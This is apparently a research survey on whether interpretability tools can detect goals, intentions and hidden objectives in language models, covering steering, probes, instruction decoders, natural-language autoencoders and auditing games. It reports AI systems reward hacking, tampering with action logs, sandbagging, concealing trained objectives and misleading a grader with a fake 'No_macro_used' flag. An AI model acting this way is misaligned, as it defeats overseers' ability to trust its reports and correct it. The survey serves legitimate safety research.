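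What a probe reads depends on the character the model is playing, which is a problem for anyone who wants to read the model's own goals. For the ordinary Qwen assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, a probe trained on one was useless on the other. Steering along the direction also did not control Qwen's choices the way it had controlled Gemma's.

A direction in a model's activations can track a preference without controlling it. In *The Value Axis* (2026), researchers trained 50 models, each to prefer a particular word. In 44 of them, that word more often ranked highest along a direction the researchers call the value axis. But steering the preferred option along that axis didn't make the model choose it more often, whereas steering along a second direction did. This test therefore gives no sign that the model uses the value axis to choose.

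### How often steering fails

Steering is unreliable even when the aim is only to change a trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) made a vector for each of 36 datasets and found that some worked well, but others worked poorly and pushed the model the wrong way on some prompts. The best vectors came from datasets where the difference between the prompt with the behaviour and the prompt without it had roughly the same direction in every pair. If one pair differs along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), their average lies at 45 degrees to both and represents neither well.

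The effect of steering also depends on its strength. According to *Why Steering Works* (2026), weak steering changes the log-odds of the preferred behaviour roughly in proportion to its strength. If each unit of strength adds 1 to the log-odds, the chance of a behaviour rises from 50% to 73% after one unit and 88% after two. Strong enough steering moves the activations outside the range in which the model works normally, and the effect collapses. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites other studies in which steering made text less coherent or forced a trade-off between the desired behaviour and the model's capabilities.

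Defenders of steering have some good replies. Many of the failures are predictable, because researchers can measure how well the pairs agree before they use a vector. *From Stories to Features* made vectors for 1,035 pairs of opposite features and steered three families of models with them, so the famous successes are probably not isolated cases. The *Science* researchers also found that newer and larger models were easier to steer, although Gilg and colleagues had more trouble with the larger of their two models. A direction that fails to steer a model can still be useful for reading it, since the probe predicted Qwen's preferences very well.

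These replies support G2 and G3 for traits and preferences. They don't establish that a direction which changes behaviour reliably is a goal.

### What a goal predicts that a habit doesn't

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) point out that a goal, unlike a habit, combines with other goals and with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch.

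Suppose that steering an AI purchasing agent along some direction makes it order more often from a supplier called Northgate. There are at least five explanations, and they come apart when Northgate's website goes down:

| What the direction represents | Effect of steering | When the website is down |
|---|---|---|
| A concept brought to mind | Northgate comes up more often, in any context | The agent still mentions Northgate, but buys elsewhere |
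| A style | The agent writes like Northgate's advertisements | It praises the next supplier in the same way |
| A trait, such as loyalty | The agent stays with any supplier it has used before | It returns to another familiar supplier |
| A habit | The agent places orders on Northgate's website | It tries the website again, then gives up |
| A goal of buying from Northgate | The agent orders from Northgate | It phones Northgate or finds a reseller |

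The evaluator has to run the same test without steering, because a competent agent might phone a supplier anyway. Suppose steering raises the share of orders that go to Northgate from 20% to 80% while the website works. If steering raises the share from 2% to 60% when the website is down, the direction looks like a goal, but if the share only rises to 3%, the direction looks like a habit. A small increase could also mean that the agent doesn't know how to phone a supplier, so the evaluator has to check whether it can.

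Psychologists use a related test called devaluation, in which they change the value of an outcome and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, a rat learns to find water in a maze, and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, it was probably pursuing the water. If it keeps going there, it has a habit. In the purchasing example, the evaluator could tell the agent that its company now owns a better supplier, or that Northgate has gone out of business.

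Abel and Ho's point about combining goals suggests another test. A rat that wants a big piece of cheese and two small ones on either side should find a route that collects all three. Averaging the best route for the big piece and the left one with the best route for the big piece and the right one may send the rat straight up the middle, where it misses both small pieces. If two directions represent goals, adding both should lead a model to look for an action that serves both goals. A blend of the two behaviours would be evidence against the directions representing goals. Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, and both effects appeared. But both changes push the network towards the corner, so it didn't have to find a compromise.

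*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether any such test can determine a system's goal. A player who wins a tennis match might have been trying to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. The paper concludes that attributing a goal only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. An evaluator who finds that an agent gets around a blocked website has still learned something useful about what it will do next, even though no finite set of tests can exclude every rival description of its goal.

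Language models raise a further difficulty because they are trained on text full of people pursuing goals. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced similar states in them. None ruled out that the model was only extrapolating from text about how people behave. A steered model might likewise get around an obstacle because a determined character in a story would. This may matter little for safety if the model actually makes the phone call, but it matters more when the only evidence is what the model writes about its wishes.

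### Which experiments come close

The experiments on personas and the 512 concepts mainly examined what steered models wrote, and the models faced no obstacles to reaching an outcome. Gilg and colleagues let their models choose between tasks, but both tasks were always available, so the models never had to overcome an obstacle to get the one they preferred.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested, without steering, whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. Researchers asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and told them that success would lead to a certain outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome then compared the quality of the texts in pairs. The paper reports a gap between preference and behaviour. A direction that controls what a model picks may therefore have little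 to do with what it will work to achieve.

The maze network does slightly better. It took different routes to an edited target in different mazes, so the edit didn't just trigger a fixed sequence of moves. But the mazes had no loops, so blocking the path to the cheese would have left no other way to reach it.

Shih and colleagues came closer, though they studied tasks instead of goals. They trained language models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then edited the activations at one written state, leaving the text as it was. If the model was computing from the edited state, its next answer should apply the next move to that state. This happened in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. One would want a goal direction to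 work the same way, with the edited part staying the same while the behaviour adapts to new circumstances.

The function vectors failed a similar test. Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but swapped the labels the model had to use for its answers. Unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse with them, so part of the effect was a push towards particular words. The vectors were also 26 and 77 times larger than the change the task normally causes in the activations. When scaled down to that size, they had less than 2% of the reference effect. The researchers tested only one task and one layer in each model, but their results show that steering can produce the right output without recreating the state that normally leads to it.

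*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing a blocked route. It studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square, linear probes could detect whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these readings formed a plan. In one puzzle, the plan began with an obvious route that couldn't work, then changed to a longer one that could. The researchers could also steer the network by altering the plan in its activations.

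The probes detected this network finding new means to its goal, but they didn't measure the goal itself, which was to get boxes onto targets in every puzzle. A goal that never changes doesn't need its own direction, because training can build it into the weights that turn a board into a plan. The same may be true of the maze network, whose activations had to record where the cheese was but not that it was worth reaching. G1 assumes that some representation of a goal is active while the system chooses. That is most plausible for goals that vary, such as those a user sets in a prompt, and least plausible for a fixed goal that a model brings to every task.

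## Can an agent's current aim be decoded while it works?

If G1 holds anywhere, it should hold for the current aims that users set in prompts. People monitoring an agent also want to know these aims, but persona vectors track lasting traits instead.

### An agent in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such an aim in GPT-OSS-20B. The model moved through a text grid in which # was a wall, A its own position and G the goal. The prompt told it to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time. It could always see the whole grid. In trials with parts of the grid hidden, even the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking walked into known dead ends, which would have made it hard to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

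The researchers used 300 grids, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from no internal walls to a full maze. The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model was therefore responding to the task rather than to a quirk such as a preference for moving right.

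Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to G, the agent fetched the key and reached G every time. This resembles the blocked-route test for a goal, except that the prompt had already explained that the agent should fetch the key first if the path was blocked.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. This resembles the devaluation test for telling goals from habits. The agent mostly ignored the key, but still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the agent's mistaken moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, against 76% in the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. On this evidence, the agent was pursuing the goal it had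 been set, but a habit sometimes diverted it.

### Reading the map and the plan

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict what each grid square contained, using activations recorded just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe got 39% of squares right and a nonlinear probe got 76%, so the model's information about the grid isn't stored as a few simple directions. The nonlinear probe found between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its top prediction for the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position.

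They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves. The decoder had to output all ten at once, so that it couldn't use earlier moves to predict later ones.

| What the researchers decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Distance to the goal (nonlinear probe) | off by 3.2 steps | off by 2.7 steps |

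Reasoning made the map harder to decode from the agent's activations but the next move easier. From the fifth move onwards, the decoder did better with activations from before the reasoning. With those earlier activations, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% (0.25⁵) for random guessing. That baseline is easy to beat, though, because a decoder that had learned only that sensible paths rarely double back would do better than chance.

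When an agent makes a wrong move, it may have lost track of its goal or it may be wrong about where things are. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by working out the best moves on the map that a probe decoded from the model. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that many of them came from an inaccurate picture of the grid. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid (87%) better than the decoded map (82.5%), so the probe had recovered only a rough copy of the information the model was using.

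The researchers were less successful at changing the map than at reading it. They made pairs of grids with the goal or the agent in different places, so that the right move differed, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying at a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Copying at every layer did, but that replaces everything the model has computed about the grid, which is close to showing it another grid. In the maze network, by contrast, Mini and colleagues could often redirect the agent by editing one number.

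### When the prompt already states the goal

In every run of the main experiment, the prompt told the agent to reach G. Only G's position varied, so the map probe could learn only the goal's position. An agent told to avoid G would also need to track where G was, and the same probe might give the same reading. The probes are good evidence that the model tracks what matters to its task, but they don't show whether it aims to reach a place or only tracks where that place is.

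A better test would keep the grid fixed and vary the instruction, for instance between reaching G, avoiding G and visiting every corner. A probe that distinguished these instructions would be detecting something closer to an aim, but it might still be detecting only the instruction's words. The most useful cases are therefore those in which the agent disregards some of its instructions or pursues something nobody asked for.

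A model can also represent someone else's aim. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied what a user is trying to accomplish with a message, which may differ from its literal content. Probes could decode this intent several layers before it affected the output. Some models ignored the intent in their normal answers, although steering could make them act on it. A monitor that found an intent in a model's activations would therefore need to determine whose it was and whether the model was acting on it.

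### Recovering a list of instructions

Agents often work from long prompts that contain many instructions, some of which an attacker may have hidden in a web page or an email. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained an interpreter that turns a model's activations into a list of instructions. The interpreter reuses the weights of the model it examines, Qwen3.5-9B, with small trained additions. Its only input is the activations from one middle layer over the last 128 tokens of the model's response.

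The training rewards a list for coverage, which is the share of the real instructions it includes, and penalises hallucination, which is the share of its items that have no support:

reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

Suppose a prompt contains five instructions, and the interpreter lists three of them and invents a fourth item. Coverage is 3/5 = 0.6 and hallucination is 1/4 = 0.25. A four-item list is neither too long nor too short, so the reward is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5.

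Gressel and colleagues compared PRISM with Activation Oracles, an earlier method that answers questions about activations. They also compared it with GPT-5.5, which read only the text of the response. The table gives the coverage of each:

| Type of prompt | PRISM | Activation Oracles | GPT-5.5 (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.977 | 0.898 | 0.919 |
| Role and style constraints | 0.761 | 0.398 | 0.444 |
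| Hidden objectives | 0.646 | 0.417 | 0.461 |
| Instructions planted by an attacker | 0.685 | 0.429 | 0.536 |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.536 | 0.590 |

PRISM's hallucination rate averaged 2%. Its coverage of covert or planted instructions, which matter most for security, was 0.760, compared with 0.546 for GPT-5.5. It also reached 0.772 on almost 25,000 examples from three public collections of such attacks, although it had not trained on any of them.

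To find the source of this information, Gressel and colleagues kept the response the same but stopped it from drawing on the prompt while they recorded the activations. Coverage fell to 0.538, slightly below what GPT-5.5 achieved by reading the response. PRISM was at a disadvantage because it had never been given activations recorded this way and GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model. Still, the result suggests that much of PRISM's advantage comes from the prompt, which whoever runs the agent normally has. Qwen3.5-9B made the study's answer key by listing the instructions in each prompt, and people who checked 180 of the items found 176 correct, so reading the prompt may be the easier way to find an instruction that is in it.

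PRISM also recovers instructions that the model refuses to follow. Qwen3.5-9B complied with none of 1,500 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark, yet PRISM's coverage of the adversarial instructions was 0.615. PRISM recovers what somebody asked the model to do, which may not be what the model is trying to do. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this and propose, as the next step, labelling each instruction by whether the model followed, refused or ignored it.

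### Catching an aim nobody asked for

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to work out how to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught. Reading their prompts would not have revealed this aim, and some of the models tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

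Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three agent benchmarks and three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max). Goodfire, an interpretability company, computed a direction for reward hacking by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic code examples. According to the company, the resulting probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by language models that monitor an agent's written reasoning.

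To check what the direction represents, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who build computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another was about a network that had to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in the maps. Because the direction was found from code but also responds to these passages, it probably represents something general, such as gaming a measure.

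The same passages also call for caution because they describe other people and machines cheating. The direction is active when a model reads about cheating, so it might also be active in an honest agent that is repairing a cheat detector. Goodfire's title says that models "know" they are reward hacking. Under Chalmers's distinction between a concept and an attitude, the model would have to represent the proposition that it is cheating now and take it to be true, which requires more than an active concept of cheating. A monitor may not need to detect such knowledge, provided the direction is rarely active in honest runs.

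The usefulness of such a probe depends on how common cheating is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it catches 90% of reward hacking and wrongly flags 10% of honest runs. Out of 1,000 runs, half of them hacked, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are right. If developers then fix their training so that only 1% of runs involve hacking, the same probe raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms are right. If 96% of runs involved hacking, even a probe that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time. A monitor's false-alarm rate on honest runs therefore matters at least as much as how much hacking it catches.

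### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude handled the question about Dallas, also studied how it writes a rhyming couplet. The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses the experiment in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write such a line one word at a time and look for a rhyme at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it.

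The evidence suggests that Claude plans ahead. A feature for "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. When the feature was active, the second line was likely to end in "rabbit", and suppressing the feature made that ending unlikely. The feature also influenced the words in between, which had to make sense and lead up to "rabbit".

This comes closer to reading an aim than the grid experiment does. The prompt called for a rhyme but didn't mention rabbits, so the feature can't be a trace of the instruction. It could be decoded in advance and the model used it, so this case satisfies G1 and G3. But the aim lasted only one line and concerned the model's own next few words. An evaluator worried about an agent's plans wants to know what outcomes in the world the agent is aiming for, hours or days ahead.

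### An aim, or a pointer to a skill?

A language model given the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", and then the word "up", will usually answer "down". Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), found that a small number of attention heads carry the task from the examples to the answer, in the form of a vector. Shih and colleagues used this kind of vector for steering. It also works in a prompt with no examples, so with the vector for opposites, a model that reads only the word "common" answers "rare".

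Williams asks whether function vectors and features like the one for "rabbit" are intentions. He takes five properties of human intentions from the philosophical literature, especially Michael Bratman's work, and checks whether the representations have each one.

| Property | What it involves | Williams's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Its job is to bring something about, as an intention to put beer in the fridge does | Some evidence |
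| Distality | It can concern the distant future, such as retirement | Fairly strong, over short spans of text |
| Abstraction | It can leave the details open, like an intention to find a well-paid job | Fairly strong |
| Commitment | It settles on one option and resists reconsideration | Weakest |
| Planning | It prompts a search for means and rules out conflicting plans | Fairly strong, with caveats |

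Whether function vectors have a directive function depends on what counts as a function. If any role in producing behaviour counts, they have one. On a stricter view, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. Much of a language model's training is predicting the next word of texts that people have already written, so the vector's power to direct the model's own writing might then be only a side effect. Williams describes the overall result as mixed. In an abstract on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, he concludes that these representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human ones in important ways.

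A function vector could equally be a pointer to a skill. Typing a program's name starts the program, though the name contains none of its code. Similarly, the vector for opposites starts a process that finds opposites, but the knowledge of which words are opposites is elsewhere in the model. We can't tell from the vector alone whether it means "aim to give the opposite" or "run the routine for opposites".

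Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. The aim of giving an opposite is the same in both formats, so a vector that represented the aim should have changed little, whereas a pointer to a routine could easily change if each format used a different routine. Shih and colleagues found that steering didn't adapt when they swapped the answer labels, which also suggests something narrower than an aim. But Opiełka and colleagues identified "concept vectors" that are more stable across formats, so models may also represent tasks more abstractly.

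A model's internals separate choosing a task from carrying it out. Suppose a researcher damaged the parts of a model that find opposites but left alone the function vector, which encodes the choice of task. The model would still be set to give an opposite but would get it wrong. If she removed the examples from the prompt instead, the parts that find opposites would be intact, but nothing would trigger them. Because the choice of task fits into one vector while the skill is spread across the weights, a researcher may be able to read which task a model is doing long before she understands how it does it.

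This somewhat supports the idea that current aims are easier to read than abilities. But having a goal involves more than choosing a task. If a model had the goal of giving a word's opposite and its usual routine failed, it would look for another way, perhaps by checking a dictionary. Function vectors haven't been shown to produce this behavior.

### Objections from philosophers

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to the method of finding a representation, checking it against a list like Williams's, and concluding that it is a belief, a desire or an intention. They argue that probes are too coarse to rule out similar states. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it, and either acceptance or belief would guide what she says in court. We can tell the two apart only by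 changing the evidence or the stakes and watching what she does.

Williams rates the model lower on commitment because other suitable rhymes still influence the line after the model has chosen one. Friedman and Duede reply that people who plan well keep a backup in mind and often carry out their first plan in a way that leaves the backup open. The same activations could therefore reflect either weak commitment or careful planning.

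Friedman and Duede think researchers need to study how a model behaves in many settings before they can know what to look for inside it. They compare this to a case from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and scientists studied their responses using signals that covered the whole fish, until they watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produce narrow signals. When they tested narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

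The grid experiment partly supports them. The best evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal came from its behaviour with the key and the door, while the probes mainly helped explain its mistakes. Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Decoding the position of G isn't a severe test of whether the agent wants to reach it, because an agent that merely kept track of G would also pass.

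Their objection is weaker against experiments that change a model's internals and its circumstances together, as Shih and colleagues did when they edited a written state and then changed the next move. The objection also applies to behaviour. Friedman and Duede accept that a model's behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and that a model may act differently if it detects that somebody is watching. In one of their examples, a story-like answer deserves extra checking because made-up answers tend to read more like stories. That is a statistical sign, much like a probe's reading, and it could fail in new settings for the same reasons.

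Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more hopeful about studying models' internals. They point out that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but that "we have perfect internal access" to the models. Researchers can read all the numbers inside a model, but they still have to work out what the numbers mean, and in every experiment here they did so with the help of prompts or behaviour whose meaning they already knew.

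In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard doubt that any test can determine a system's goal. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, they argue that behavioural measures break down when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact. But in a paper on AI and art written with Williams and others, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that at least some generative models may have the kinds of intention that making art requires.

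Internal evidence can partly reveal an agent's current aim. If an agent walks left when G is on the right, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it isn't trying to reach G or is wrong about where G is. A probe trained on the true positions of G gives separate evidence about where the agent locates G, which can favour one explanation over the other. The probe can't distinguish "reach G" from "do what the user asked" when the user has asked the agent to reach G, because both aims go with the same map and the same moves. The aims would lead to different moves if the user asked for something else halfway through, but a probe trained only on runs without such a change would have had no chance to learn the difference.

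## What did auditors find when they searched for hidden abilities and hidden objectives?

Arghal and colleagues knew where the goal was when they looked for it inside their agent, but an auditor examining a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden ability or objective, or what that might be. Researchers recreate this situation with auditing games, in which one team builds a hidden ability or objective into a model and another team tries to find it without knowing how the first team trained the model.

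### Five models, two of them sandbagging

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had a red team prepare five models, each named after a tree:

| Model | Made from | What the red team did to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained it to sandbag on many kinds of test |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained it to sandbag only on hacking challenges, and to overuse double negatives |
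| Baobab | Devstral Small | Trained it to overuse double negatives |
| Maple | Mistral Large | Trained it to switch languages now and then while reasoning |
| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B | Added layers that do nothing, so that it looked larger |

The red team locked Cedar and Oak with passwords, as Greenblatt and colleagues had done with their models. Cedar's password is a string of meaningless tokens, and Oak's is a list of available tools indented by two spaces instead of four. Without their passwords, both models sandbag by imitating the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so their errors look like honest mistakes.

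A blue team of three or four people had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, and on which tests. Oak and Cedar were sandbagging, and the other three were honest. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. It classified only Oak correctly, accusing all three honest models and concluding that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, one of the honest models, but no longer suspected Oak, so it got two out of five right. It would also have got two right by accusing every model, and three by accusing none.

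The blue team gave Yew a 95% chance of sandbagging, although Yew is a padded copy of the model the team used as a trusted reference. Yew looked like a larger model, so the team expected more from it and found its ordinary failures suspicious. Changing the prompt didn't help much to detect sandbagging, because it raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's, even when the new prompt was unrelated to the test.

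The blue team also trained deception probes on activations recorded while each model pretended to be an honest or a dishonest character. The probe scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on the trusted model across many tests. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores were also higher without its password than with it, even after controlling for whether its answers were correct. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, with higher scores when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

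The probes failed on Oak, scoring it no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. They also responded to double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and so raised false alarms on both Baobab and Oak. The red team had expected deception probes to do worse on hacking challenges, because a model can fail one without stating anything false. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, though using them would have improved its verdicts somewhat.

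Training worked much better. The blue team fine-tuned the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem from a test. This raised Cedar's performance above the level its password unlocked. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but the researchers did so afterwards, and Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the gain from training can overstate how much a model was holding back.

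Fine-tuning on a demonstration sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so auditors continued to suspect it of sandbagging. The method is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The demonstration also sometimes has to come from the same test. Cedar improved on most tests after fine-tuning on a demonstration from a different one, but demonstrations from other tests barely improved Oak's performance on hacking.

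Taylor and colleagues caution that a model trained to imitate a weaker one may learn to underperform automatically, without representing itself as underperforming. If so, there was less for their probes to detect than there would be in a model that had decided to sandbag.

### A model trained to please its graders

An earlier game hid an aim instead of an ability. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the flaws of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the training in two stages:

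1. The model learned from a collection of text that included made-up documents about a paper from the University of Oxford. The imaginary paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases when answering users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

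The other five biases can show whether the model has a goal or just 47 habits. Separate habits wouldn't lead the model to act on a bias it had never practised acting on, but aiming for high scores would.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Two techniques in the game were ways around the model's training to conceal its aim. One had the model write the user's next message, and the other had it continue plain text outside the chat format. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier work on this model depended on access to its training data, which contained the made-up documents.

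Other researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the made-up documents. So the autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search the model's training data.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to do without the training data by using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in English. It is made from two copies of the model under study:

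1. The first copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
2. The second copy reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation accurately, and trains the second to rebuild it better.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

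FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its rebuilt version and h̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and h̄, and 0.15 between activations and their rebuilt versions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect copy would score 1, and guessing h̄ every time would score 0. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6–0.8.

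This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They stay readable largely because the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude. Many of the details are false. For example, one description named a Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but never mentioned that chronicle. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

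Editing a description can also change what the model does. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in its NLA descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often. The original preference for even numbers is fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

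NLA descriptions also showed signs of an aim during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for one task ruled out macros (a kind of shortcut in code), but the model used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. The model didn't explain why in its written output, but the NLA descriptions referred to a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it.

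Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs in an audit by having agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Agents that could only talk to the model and read NLA descriptions could do this without any training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions linking the chocolate to known reward-model biases. A sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects the biases.

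The NLA's own training text didn't include the made-up documents either. But the NLA began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. Some of what the NLA wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the activation it was describing. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to find the objective, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the objective could be read from the activations.

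The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint included references to reward models, while the output of one trained two thirds of the way through included references to individual biases but not to reward models. An auditor who had looked only at the later layer might have found the biases and missed the objective behind them. The NLA gave agents no advantage when they could search only the text from the first stage of training, because they often looked up "reward model" and found the documents almost at once.

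### Fifty-six models with hidden tendencies

A result from one model may not hold for others, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattery, inventing citations, opposing AI regulation and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two versions learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

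An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
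| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that do look inside helped with only one group, the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. With models that had the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

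Some failures occurred because the agent didn't follow up on useful evidence from its tools. In a model that cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent saw them and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made the agent's audits worse, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. But a sparse autoencoder helped the agent identify one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 without it.

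Most of the 14 behaviours are propensities in the sense used here, not goals. One model is meant to make its users emotionally attached, which is closer to a goal. But flattery, for example, is a habit that shows in ordinary replies, and the agent reliably found it by chatting. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how hard it would be to find a goal that rarely affects what a model writes.

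### Evaluation awareness

Auditors of commercial models have no known answer to check their findings against, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by Upstox, found that suspicion of being tested had a "moderate effect" on the model's behaviour, generally making it more compliant with safety expectations.

A model can suspect a test without writing that it does. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA description of the same run included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

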